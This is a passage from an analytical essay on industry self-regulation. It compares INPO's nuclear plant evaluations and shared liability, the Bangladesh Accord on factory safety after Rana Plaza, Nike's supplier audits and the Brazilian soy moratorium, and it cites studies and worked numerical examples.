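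If the gap is large enough, the team writes up an "area for improvement", according to INPO executive Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The company must deal with it, and INPO checks that it has. The team also scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive in person.

Between visits, members send INPO operating data every month. A plant with three reactors can use the data to compare them with one another, and head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry. INPO also analyses mishaps and sends out warnings, some with recommendations that every member must act on.

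INPO's teams watch people do the work, whereas the auditors behind Responsible Care certificates examined management systems. A plant also cannot choose a lenient inspector, as factories in Gujarat could when they hired their own auditors. However, visiting inspectors know that colleagues of the people they criticise may one day inspect their own plant, which could tempt both sides to be lenient. The main safeguard against this is INPO's permanent staff, who have no plant to protect.

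Members may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. It reasons that plant workers will speak frankly only if nobody can use their words against them. But the secrecy also prevents people living near a plant from learning its score and makes it hard for independent researchers to test whether the scores predict anything.

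### What a poor rating costs

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. If a member ignores a serious safety problem or keeps performing badly, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive, then with its board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In response, senior executives conducted a review that gave INPO more authority, and its pressure has since led to changes of leadership.

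Chief executives also put pressure on one another. According to a 2010 Claims Journal report, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, they must attend a meeting about INPO's plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain to the rest what went wrong and what they will do about it. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known study of INPO, described Pate showing the assembled executives each company's ratings by name. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

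The ratings also have financial consequences. Members have authorised INPO to give its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together. NEIL checks the reports for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant, and INPO says its evaluations influence what members pay. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, so no operator can go without cover.

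When INPO's staff find something that a company should report to the NRC, they alert the company's managers. If the company has broken federal rules and doesn't report it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out, despite its secrecy.

The NRC also accepts that training programmes approved by INPO's accrediting board meet federal rules, and in return it inspects training less often. If the board withdraws its approval, the company must tell the NRC why, and a serious failure brings an immediate federal inspection. A private judgement about training quality can therefore become a legal problem within days, a stronger penalty than any the chemical association had.

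### Paying for one another's accidents

Nuclear companies share a reputation, as chemical companies do, but they also share a bill. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear accidents, each large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors pay into a common pool, whichever plant failed. The most they can owe is $158.0 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million. With 95 reactors taking part, the total available after one accident is:

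$500m + 95 × ($158.0m + $7.9m) ≈ $16.3 billion

Beyond that, Congress would decide whether to provide more. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at a plant it did not help run.

This gives each owner a reason to care how the others behave, but probably not enough reason to pay for INPO. Suppose, as an invented example, that every reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up the whole pool. For the owner of ten reactors, the expected cost of accidents at the other 85 is:

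85 × 0.0001 × $1.66bn ≈ $14 million a year

If INPO halved the risk, the owner would save $7 million a year, less than its share of INPO's budget, which would be about $11.6 million (ten reactors out of 95). The assumed risk is also high, because insurers paid only about $71 million over Three Mile Island and the industry has never had to use the pool. When the utilities founded INPO, an owner's exposure was only $5 million per reactor. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988.

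The larger risk to owners is how the public and politicians might react to an accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). After an American accident, every owner could lose its plants, even those with perfect records. A reactor is worth billions of dollars and has no other use, so its owner cannot move into another business if the public turns against nuclear power.

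Shared liability does less to make a company careful with its own plant, because after an accident the company at fault owes the pool no more per reactor than any other company. Its biggest worry should be losing the reactor and years of income.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom, a plant in southern Pennsylvania with two working reactors, is the usual example of INPO's influence. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had known of problems there since at least 1984. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, an INPO study concluded in December 1985 that the company's performance was still getting worse. By spring 1986 the company thought it was making progress. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

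Pate then called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a breakdown in its management. Early in 1988 he wrote to the company, describing the history of INPO's evaluations and recommending changes. His letter became public, and within months the company's chairman and president had both left. The reactors restarted in 1989 under new managers.

INPO's pressure worked at Peach Bottom, but only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had apparently identified the decline 15 months before the NRC acted, and its private warnings did not end it. With the plant closed, the company was losing money every day and its executives had no good answer to Pate's criticism. His letter probably hastened their departure, though directors facing a long shutdown might have replaced them anyway.

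INPO and the NRC both failed to catch corrosion in time at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor vessel's steel lid found a hole in it about six inches deep. Leaking boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had eaten the steel away. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

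The acid had been corroding the lid for years. Workers had seen rust-coloured deposits on it in 2000, and managers restarted the reactor without removing all of them. INPO's teams had visited regularly during that time, and the NRC had inspectors permanently on site. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February.

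Davis-Besse is a serious counterexample because all the incentives described so far were in place. FirstEnergy had a billion-dollar asset to protect, colleagues who would suffer from an accident, an insurer with access to INPO's reports and a strict regulator. It still put off a costly inspection. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined the company $5.45 million. INPO began reviewing the cooling systems of similar reactors in 2003, and says in the NRC report that it did so because of several cases of corrosion from leaks.

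### What the performance figures can show

According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 their average output had been above 90% of the maximum for three years. INPO says the median plant was above 93% at the end of 2024, but its measure, the capability factor, leaves out losses that managers cannot control, so it runs a little higher than the older figures. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are close to record lows.

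Emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures compared with 2021, but admits this is "proving to be challenging".

High output is also an imperfect sign of safety. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, and Place told Camacho that recovering from a simple scram costs about $10 million. But a company can also keep output high for a while by postponing an inspection, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

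The greater difficulty is that every American plant has belonged to INPO from the beginning, so there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for Responsible Care. Much else has also changed since 1979. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and companies closed some of their worst reactors, which raised the industry average. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought up plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that these last two changes raised output at the affected reactors by about 10%.

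Reactors abroad are an imperfect comparison because foreign operators set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after the Chernobyl disaster, and it has spread INPO's methods. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a statistical model in 1998 and found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to Camacho. Because there are no non-members to compare against, the result of such a model depends on what it assumes plants would have done without INPO.

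INPO's special campaigns might provide better evidence. Between 1999 and 2003, main generator failures that interrupted output doubled. INPO began sending teams to review generators in 2004, stopped when performance improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 after problems increased again. The reviews seem to have helped until they stopped, but a campaign that starts in an unusually bad year will often seem to work because the next few years tend to be closer to normal. Comparing plants that had an early visit with similar plants still waiting for one would help separate the two explanations. INPO presumably has the records to do this, but it keeps results for individual plants confidential.

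### Professional norms or outside pressure

Rees argued that INPO changed what people in the industry thought their job was. Before 1979, many utilities ran reactors much as they ran coal plants, until something broke. INPO's early leaders came largely from the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme, which had insisted on exact procedures, constant training and prompt reporting of mistakes. Through inspections, training and meetings, they taught civilian managers to see these habits as part of being a competent professional. A manager who had absorbed them would feel ashamed of a sloppy control room even if it broke no rules.

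This is the normative channel through which some sociologists argue a code can work without penalties. Morris's remark about his coal plants supports Rees, since it suggests that chief executives paid attention to nuclear power for different reasons. Companies also kept sharing information about mishaps after they began to compete for customers, which supports Rees too, though each company also benefits from knowing what went wrong elsewhere.

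The rival explanation is that the NRC and the insurers, more than INPO, changed how plants were run. The regulator could close a plant, and INPO's high standards were a way to avoid its attention. The insurer could charge more for a badly run plant. Rees himself recognised that INPO drew much of its influence from the regulator behind it. Peach Bottom fits this view better than his, because INPO's criticism achieved little there until the NRC acted.

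The two explanations are hard to separate within one industry, but evidence from other industries shows how they can combine. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. They asked which facilities that had promised to regulate themselves went on to improve their practices and obey the law.

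Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel attribute this to managers' motives. Frequent inspection reminds managers that compliance matters and assures them that their rivals aren't getting away with cheating. A direct threat gives them a reason to promise whatever will end the threat, and can weaken their sense that they are acting because it is right.

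Selection bias, rather than an effect on motives, could also explain the finding about threats. Companies that volunteer before anyone threatens them may have been more conscientious from the start, and the threat may merely have brought in companies that never meant to change. Either way, a promise made under threat is a poor predictor of later conduct.

They also found that facilities with a history of breaking the law were much less likely to follow through. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement and is of limited use in reforming the worst performers. A club that includes the whole industry, such as INPO, inevitably has some of these poor performers as members.

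On this evidence, Rees and his critics may both be partly right. Nuclear plants were under heavy surveillance, and the utilities founded INPO because they feared what Washington might do, not because it had threatened a particular penalty. Short and Toffel would expect professional norms to take hold under those conditions. The comparison is loose, since a factory that exceeds its emissions limit faces far less scrutiny than a reactor. But it suggests that removing the regulator would weaken the norms too.

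### The oil industry's version

People in other industries have often proposed copying INPO, most recently for AI developers, but offshore oil drillers came closest to doing it. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated it looked at both INPO and Responsible Care. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body should supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. In its 2011 final report, the commission called for an industry safety institute and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group.

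The American Petroleum Institute set one up anyway that same year, the Center for Offshore Safety, which writes guidance, collects incident data and approves the firms that audit members' safety management systems. INPO, by contrast, sends its own inspection teams and scores every plant, and refuses to lobby for nuclear power because that could damage its credibility.

Drillers also have less reason to police one another. Other companies didn't have to pay for BP's spill through a common pool, and BP had largely insured itself, so no insurer could demand inspection reports. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, but drillers compete in technology and in bidding for oilfields, which makes them reluctant to share what they know. Drillers did share some of the damage when the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months. But the suspension ended that October, and in the meantime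 an oil company could take its rigs to another country, which a nuclear utility can't do with a reactor.

### Whether new reactor companies will join

INPO's universal membership is now in doubt for the first time, because start-ups want to build small reactors with new designs. The Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. By April, only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Oklo hoped to join it as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open, and the others gave no clear answer.

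These figures somewhat overstate the resistance. Many of the companies have never run a reactor, and the suppliers' programme is separate from the membership for licensed operators. Eleven reactor suppliers had joined, seven more had signed confidentiality agreements and five were in early talks. An adviser to Aalo said that it was "too early for us to fully commit" before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. That concern is fair, since INPO designed its reviews for large plants with hundreds of staff.

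The pressures that held the older utilities together may be weaker for these companies. Companies have to pay into the common liability pool only for reactors of at least 100 megawatts, and several of the start-ups plan much smaller ones. Those start-ups would not owe money for another company's accident, although an accident at one of their own reactors could still turn the public against everyone else's plants. They would be free riders on a reputation that the older companies pay about $110 million a year to protect.

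The NRC is planning fewer inspections of existing plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He is treating INPO as a substitute for the regulator, much as workplace inspectors seem to have treated Responsible Care. If Short and Toffel's results apply here, less federal surveillance would make companies less likely to keep the promises the NRC wants to rely on.

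Insurers could still push the start-ups towards INPO. They use its standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so a company that stays out may have to prove its plant is safe in another way.

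## Clothing factories: from brands' own codes to the Bangladesh Accord

Most big clothing brands own no factories, whereas American utilities own and run the reactors that INPO inspects. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) examines Nike's efforts to police its suppliers. It reports that in the mid-2000s Nike employed about 24,000 people directly, while more than 600,000 worked in the roughly 800 factories in 51 countries that made its products.

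During the 1990s, reports of child labour, dangerous workshops and excessive hours in clothing factories embarrassed several famous brands. The brands responded with codes of conduct that mostly bound their suppliers. The brand or an auditor decided whether a supplier had met the standards, and nobody outside the brand could force it to act on the findings.

Each brand wrote its own code, and by 2003 the World Bank estimated there were more than 1,000 corporate codes. A factory that worked for several brands had to satisfy each brand's code. People at some factories told Locke and colleagues that they moved their fire extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming.

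Critics argued that the codes mainly protected brands from lawsuits and bad publicity, and that they displaced trade unions and government inspectors, who might have done more. Defenders replied that many governments in poor countries could not inspect factories properly, so a brand's auditors might help enforce local law.

### What Nike's audits changed

Nike gave Locke and colleagues its audit records for 1998 to 2005. One type of audit scored factories on pay, hours and the treatment of workers, as a percentage of full marks. Scores averaged about 65% and ranged from about 20% to about 90%, even though all the factories worked under the same code.

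Years of inspection alone did not raise standards much. According to Locke's later summary, conditions at nearly 80% of suppliers stayed the same or got worse. The records don't include unaudited factories, which might have done even worse. Auditors may also have become better at finding problems, which would lower the scores even if conditions had not changed.

Smaller factories tended to score higher, as did factories in countries with stronger legal systems and those that Nike's staff visited more often. Locke and colleagues also found that conditions improved considerably where inspection came with help in scheduling work and improving quality and efficiency. One reason is that brands cause some of the breaches their auditors record. When a buyer changes a design late or places a rush order, the factory has to use overtime to meet the deadline.

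As part of the same project, Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar audit scores. One had reorganised its sewing into teams, and its workers earned more and each made about 150 shirts a day, compared with about 80 at the other. A comparison of two factories is weak evidence, and good management may explain both the new methods and the better treatment of workers.

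*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) studied more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Nike had encouraged them to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that cuts waste and relies on workers to spot problems. Factories that adopted it became 15 percentage points less likely to break standards, mainly those on wages and hours, than factories that had not yet done so. Health and safety did not improve. Nike did not choose the adopters at random, so their labour standards may already have been improving.

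Lean production needs experienced workers who stay, which gives a factory a reason to pay them properly but no similar reason to install a fire door. In the American chemical industry, members seem to have gained most in safety, but an explosion there destroys expensive equipment. The owner of a clothing factory may have less property to lose, because sewing machines are cheap and the building may belong to someone else.

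### How auditors affect what they find

A factory's score also depends on who inspects it and who pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, when they had less experience or training, when all the auditors were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

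According to *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a research summary from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, training in auditing helped auditors find more violations, but a higher degree did not. The summary recommends rotating auditors so that none becomes too close to a long-standing client.

These audits were not assigned at random. A supplier that pays for its own audit might run a better factory, and a returning team might find fewer problems because the factory has fixed the ones the team found last time. Leniency probably still explains part of the pattern, because in the Gujarat experiment the same audit firms reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them.

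Even a careful and honest audit could miss the greatest danger in a factory if the brand had not asked auditors to check for it. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits. Auditors had certified the factory a few weeks earlier under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions.

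### Rana Plaza and the contract that followed

Seven months later, on 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed on the edge of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. Cracks had appeared the day before. The shops and the bank on the lower floors closed, but managers at the five clothing factories upstairs ordered their workers back. The collapse killed 1,134 people and injured about 2,500. Auditors acting for brands had visited some of the factories, but their checks did not cover whether the building was sound.

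Before the collapse, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, had drafted a safety agreement for Bangladesh, but only two companies, the owner of Calvin Klein and the German retailer Tchibo, had accepted it. Dozens signed within weeks of the collapse, and the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh eventually covered more than 200 companies. Twenty-nine North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without the unions.

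| | A brand's own code | Alliance | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The brand | 29 brands and retailers | More than 200 companies and the unions |
| Inspectors | Chosen by the brand or the supplier | Firms approved by the Alliance | Engineers under an independent chief inspector |
| Who could enforce a brand's promises | Nobody outside the brand | The other members | The unions, through arbitration |

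The 2013 Accord was a five-year contract. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives ran it, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Each company paid towards the costs according to how much it bought from Bangladesh.

Signatories had to give the Accord a list of their suppliers, and the Accord's engineers inspected those factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The factory's owner and the brands agreed on a repair plan with a deadline for each fault, and the Accord published the inspection report and the plan. If a building might collapse, the inspector could call for its immediate evacuation. If repairs closed the factory, the owner had to keep paying workers for up to six months.

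A factory that missed its deadlines received warnings, and if it still refused to act, every signatory had to stop buying from it. Grain traders made a similar joint threat in Brazil's soy moratorium. One brand acting alone can seldom make such a threat effective, as an invented example shows. Suppose a factory sells $10 million of clothes a year at a profit of 3%, or $300,000, and needs repairs costing $250,000. One customer that buys a tenth of its output threatens to leave:

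profit lost = 0.1 × $300,000 = $30,000 a year

The repairs would take more than eight years to pay for themselves, and the factory might find another customer long before then. If six such customers had to leave together, the factory would lose $180,000 a year, and the repairs would pay for themselves in about 17 months.

The brands also had to agree prices and terms that made it financially possible for suppliers to carry out the repairs, and to keep buying from Bangladesh for the first two years as long as this remained commercially viable. If the unions thought a brand had broken these commitments, they could complain to the committee and then go to binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal made a decision that courts in the brand's own country could enforce.

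The unions used this power twice. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had not made suppliers meet their deadlines or helped to make repairs affordable. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The settlements kept the companies' names secret, so these brands did not suffer the publicity that a drug company faces in Britain. But they paid for failing to enforce a promise on their suppliers, and no brand's own code could have forced them to pay.

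### Inspections, repairs and factories cut off

Labour activists quoted by the newspaper Eastern Eye said that by 2021 the Accord had helped make some 1,600 factories safer for 2 million workers. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, took over the factory inspections in 2020. By then the Accord had barred well over 100 factories from supplying its signatories. The Alliance suspended more than 170 factories before it closed at the end of 2018.

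By 31 August 2026 the Bangladesh programme covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to TexTalks' trade report *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. Inspectors had made more than 76,000 visits and recorded almost 294,000 faults, and the average factory had completed 81% of its repairs. The visits average more than 40 for each factory now covered, although the total includes visits to factories that have since left. Of the codes examined so far, only INPO, which covers a small number of reactors, has inspected its members' sites as often.

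The 81% has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. It counts a missing exit sign and a weak column alike as one repair. It also depends on which factories remain in the programme. Suppose nine factories have each finished 88% of their repairs and a tenth factory only 18%, giving an average of 81%. If the programme expels the tenth factory, the average rises to 88% without any further repairs. New factories lower the average because they join with most of their repairs still to do.

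The average also obscures the hundreds of factories that still had hazards to fix, as International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledged after an accident in an industrial district near Dhaka. Most of the original deadlines had passed years earlier. Barring every late factory at once would have put hundreds of thousands of people out of work, so the inspectors had a good reason to give owners more time, although owners who expect more time have less reason to hurry.

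### What happened to workers

None of these figures shows how Bangladeshi factories would have changed without the Accord, since the collapse also led the government to tighten the law. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses six rounds of the national Labour Force Survey to estimate the combined effect of everything that followed Rana Plaza, including the brands' audits, a higher minimum wage and buyers' growing reluctance to let factories subcontract work to smaller ones.

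Their method, called synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison group from other industries. Suppose, as an invented example, that working conditions in clothing scored 50 before 2013, while textiles scored 54 and food processing 44. A mix of 60% textiles and 40% food processing matches clothing exactly:

0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 44 = 50

If textiles later reach 56 and food processing 46, the mix scores 52. A score of 60 for clothing would suggest the response to the disaster added 8 points. This is convincing only if the mix matches clothing over several earlier years, and with six survey rounds, only a few earlier years can be checked.

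Bossavie and colleagues found that working conditions improved after the reforms. Women's wages rose at first, but in the longer run both their wages and their chance of having a formal contract fell. Factories may have recovered the cost of repairs by paying workers less, or inflation may have eroded the new minimum wage, which the government revises only every few years. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, or separate the Accord's share of the improvement from the Alliance's or the government's.

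*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) avoided this problem by studying one part of the Alliance's work in a randomised trial. In 2013 Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but many existed only on paper. The Alliance ran a six-month programme to make suppliers comply. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories that supplied Alliance members to the programme and used the rest as the comparison group.

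In *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, Boudreau found that factories in the programme complied significantly better with the committee law. She also found small but statistically significant improvements in physical safety and workers' awareness of hazards, and no negative effect on wages, employment or labour productivity.

The finding of no cost is weaker than the finding of better compliance, because 84 factories is a small sample. For any outcome, a simple comparison of the two groups' averages has a standard error of:

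√(1/41 + 1/43) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

An effect would therefore have to reach about 0.43 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. Measurements taken before the programme can lower this threshold, which is presumably how the trial detected a small safety gain. The trial could still have missed a modest fall in productivity.

The gains were largest in better-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction, according to Boudreau. She concludes that outside enforcement works best where managers can respond to it, which agrees with the Nike studies. This is a problem for any code that relies on threats, because the factories that most need to change may be the least able to.

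The trial is the best evidence that pressure from buyers can make suppliers obey a safety law. It does not test the Accord's distinctive feature, a contract with unions, because the Alliance had none. It also leaves open whether committees prevent deaths. Disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are too rare for a trial of this size to measure a change in their frequency.

The contract's main contribution was probably to keep the brands involved. A brand that had made promises only to its customers could have moved its attention and money elsewhere after a few years, as the scandal faded. More than a decade after the collapse, brands that had signed the contract were still paying for inspections. The Alliance, by contrast, ended after five years, although some of its members went on to fund a successor. But the brands that signed a binding contract may have been more committed from the start,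 so the contract may not fully explain why they stayed.

### Who pays for the repairs

Factory owners complain that brands demand safer buildings without paying more for clothes. The Accord obliged brands to make sure factories could afford repairs, and unions showed in the arbitration cases that they were willing to enforce this duty. Enforcement is still difficult because prices are confidential and no rule defines a fair price. A brand can lend a supplier money and still push down the price of its next order.

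The dispute over wages in 2026 shows how much buyers' choices matter. In November the Bangladeshi government raised the monthly minimum for clothing workers by 36%, from 12,500 to 17,000 taka (about $135), after a month of protests in which two people died. Owners expected each garment to cost between 5 and 15 cents more to make. "We cannot force them to pay more because wages have increased," one owner said of the international brands in Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain*. The manufacturers' association said buyers had moved orders worth $254 million to other countries during the unrest.

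The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, made a related objection in *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, which describes multinationals moving out of Bangladesh after Rana Plaza. Some may have left, but the industry as a whole did not shrink. Its exports were worth about $28 billion in 2017, according to the economics website VoxEU, and the industry is now worth $38 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026). Exports might have grown faster without the Accord, but it did not drive most buyers away.

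Smaller factories may have lost more than large exporters, which could borrow to pay for sprinklers and stronger columns. Small workshops that depended on subcontracting could lose orders when buyers became wary of it, and their workers would then gain nothing from the improved conditions at the factories that kept the business.

### Foreign control and a local replacement

Bangladeshi owners and officials also disliked a foreign body deciding which local factories could export. A factory that the Accord had cut off went to court, and in 2018 the High Court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to stop operating in the country. Appeals gave it more time, and in 2019 it agreed to hand over to the RMG Sustainability Council. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the Council's board seats.

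That change addressed the complaint about foreign control but weakened the unions' position, because factory owners now help run the body that inspects their factories. Unions worried more that brands would no longer have binding duties under the new Council (RSC). "The problem with the RSC is it is not legally enforceable with brands," a campaigner at the Clean Clothes Campaign said, as quoted by RMG Bangladesh. H&M and Inditex, two of the biggest buyers, praised the Council.

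The dispute had to be settled in 2021, when the old contract was about to expire. The brands and unions extended it by three months and then replaced it with the International Accord. The Council carries out the inspections, while the brands remain bound to the unions by a contract under which disputes can go to arbitration. The compromise seems sensible, because inspections can be controlled locally without releasing brands from responsibility for what they buy.

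### Limits to building safety

The original Accord covered only fire, electrical and structural safety, so a factory could pass every inspection and still pay badly or dismiss workers for joining a union. The narrow scope had some advantages. Engineers can measure a column and agree whether it is strong enough, whereas auditors under the old codes had to judge everything from overtime to harassment in a short visit. It also allowed brands that would never have signed a contract on wages to sign one on safety.

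Since 2023 the Accord's complaints system has also covered some matters beyond safety, including the freedom to join a union, according to the trade publication Just Style. It still does not cover wages, and the Accord had no formal part in the dispute when protests forced 147 factories to close in 2026.

### The agreement in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that 300 companies from 26 countries had signed, its highest number yet. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which together employ over 3.4 million people. The framework agreement took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three (IndustriALL, *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*, 2023).

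Pakistan's programme, which began in 2023, covered 452 factories by the end of August 2026 and had received 780 complaints from workers. Four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they would not sign its renewal, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*. Brands outside the agreement can buy from factories that other companies have paid to inspect. They can also buy from factories that the Accord has barred, which weakens the threat of being barred for every factory.

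The separate agreement that covers Bangladesh's factories expires on 31 December 2026, so the brands and unions need a new one. In September they were still preparing to negotiate. IndustriALL had warned in April that brands might use the talks to "water it down". The brands' bargaining position is stronger than it was in 2013, when bodies were still being recovered from the collapsed Rana Plaza building and customers were asking whose labels had been found there.

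## The Brazilian soy moratorium: satellite checks, refusal to buy and competition law

The Bangladesh Accord could cut a factory off from more than 200 buyers at once. Seven years before it, Brazil's grain traders had similarly threatened to stop buying from farmers who cleared Amazon forest to plant soy.

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of cleared forest. The companies faced boycotts and damage to their reputations. By July the trade associations for Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters had announced a moratorium, a two-year ban on buying soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. Their members accounted for 90% of the Amazon soy trade (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*). The associations renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when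 they extended it indefinitely.

The ban originally covered land cleared after 24 July 2006. The cut-off later moved to 22 July 2008, to match a revision of the Forest Code, Brazil's main law on clearing private land. The code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep forest on 80% of a property and lets them clear the rest, but the traders refused soy from any land cleared after the cut-off, even legally.

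### Why the ban was easy to enforce

An Amazon farmer had few buyers other than the traders. The traders also financed much of the crop, so a farmer who lost them could lose credit as well as sales.

The rule also depended on a yes-or-no question, whether a field was forest on the cut-off date. Compliance with the Forest Code is harder to check. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, point out that owners who cleared too much before 2008 can compensate by buying certificates from other properties, so a picture of a farm doesn't show whether its owner is obeying the law.

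The Soy Working Group, made up of traders, environmental groups and government agencies, ran the checks. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite record of deforestation. When soy appeared on recently cleared land, the group identified the farm from a public register of rural properties and used field visits to help confirm the breach. It then listed the offending farms, and traders had to check the list before buying.

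Farmers could not choose a lenient checker, as factories in Gujarat once could, or hide a cleared field on inspection day. But the checks covered only clearings larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, according to a case study by Rausch, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Those municipalities contained 98% of the Amazon's soy area in the 2018/19 season, so leaving out small clearings was probably the more serious gap.

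Recorded breaches were rare. By the time of the 2020 study, the group had found 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rule, or 1.4% of all the soy grown in the Amazon. Gibbs and colleagues compared compliance with the moratorium and with the Forest Code in Mato Grosso, the state that grew 85% of the Amazon's soy. Traders had excluded 115 farms there under the moratorium, while at least 627 soy farms had cleared forest illegally during the same period. Gibbs and colleagues concluded that farmers were about five times as likely to break the Forest Code as the moratorium.

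That comparison makes the moratorium look somewhat better than it was, because the ban applied only to the part of a farm where soy grew. A farmer who illegally cleared another part of the property for cattle could still sell soy to the traders.

### How much forest it saved

In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of the Amazon's new soy fields replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares, according to Gibbs and colleagues. In the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna and woodland region the moratorium did not cover, between 11% and 23% of each year's new soy still replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013.

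These figures show that farmers stopped planting soy directly on cleared forest. Total deforestation may not have fallen, though, since a farmer could buy old pasture for soy and the rancher who sold it could clear forest elsewhere.

Heilmayr and colleagues measured deforestation itself, using satellite data for points on a two-kilometre grid. They made two comparisons. Inside the Amazon they compared land suitable for soy with land that was not, because the ban should mainly have protected the former. They then made the same comparison in the nearby Cerrado, to allow for anything, such as a fall in the price of soy, that affected soy land in both regions. After 2006, yearly deforestation on soy land fell relative to other land by 0.98 percentage points in the Amazon and by 0.42 points in the Cerrado. The simplest estimate of the moratorium's effect is the difference between them:

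0.98 − 0.42 = 0.56 percentage points a year

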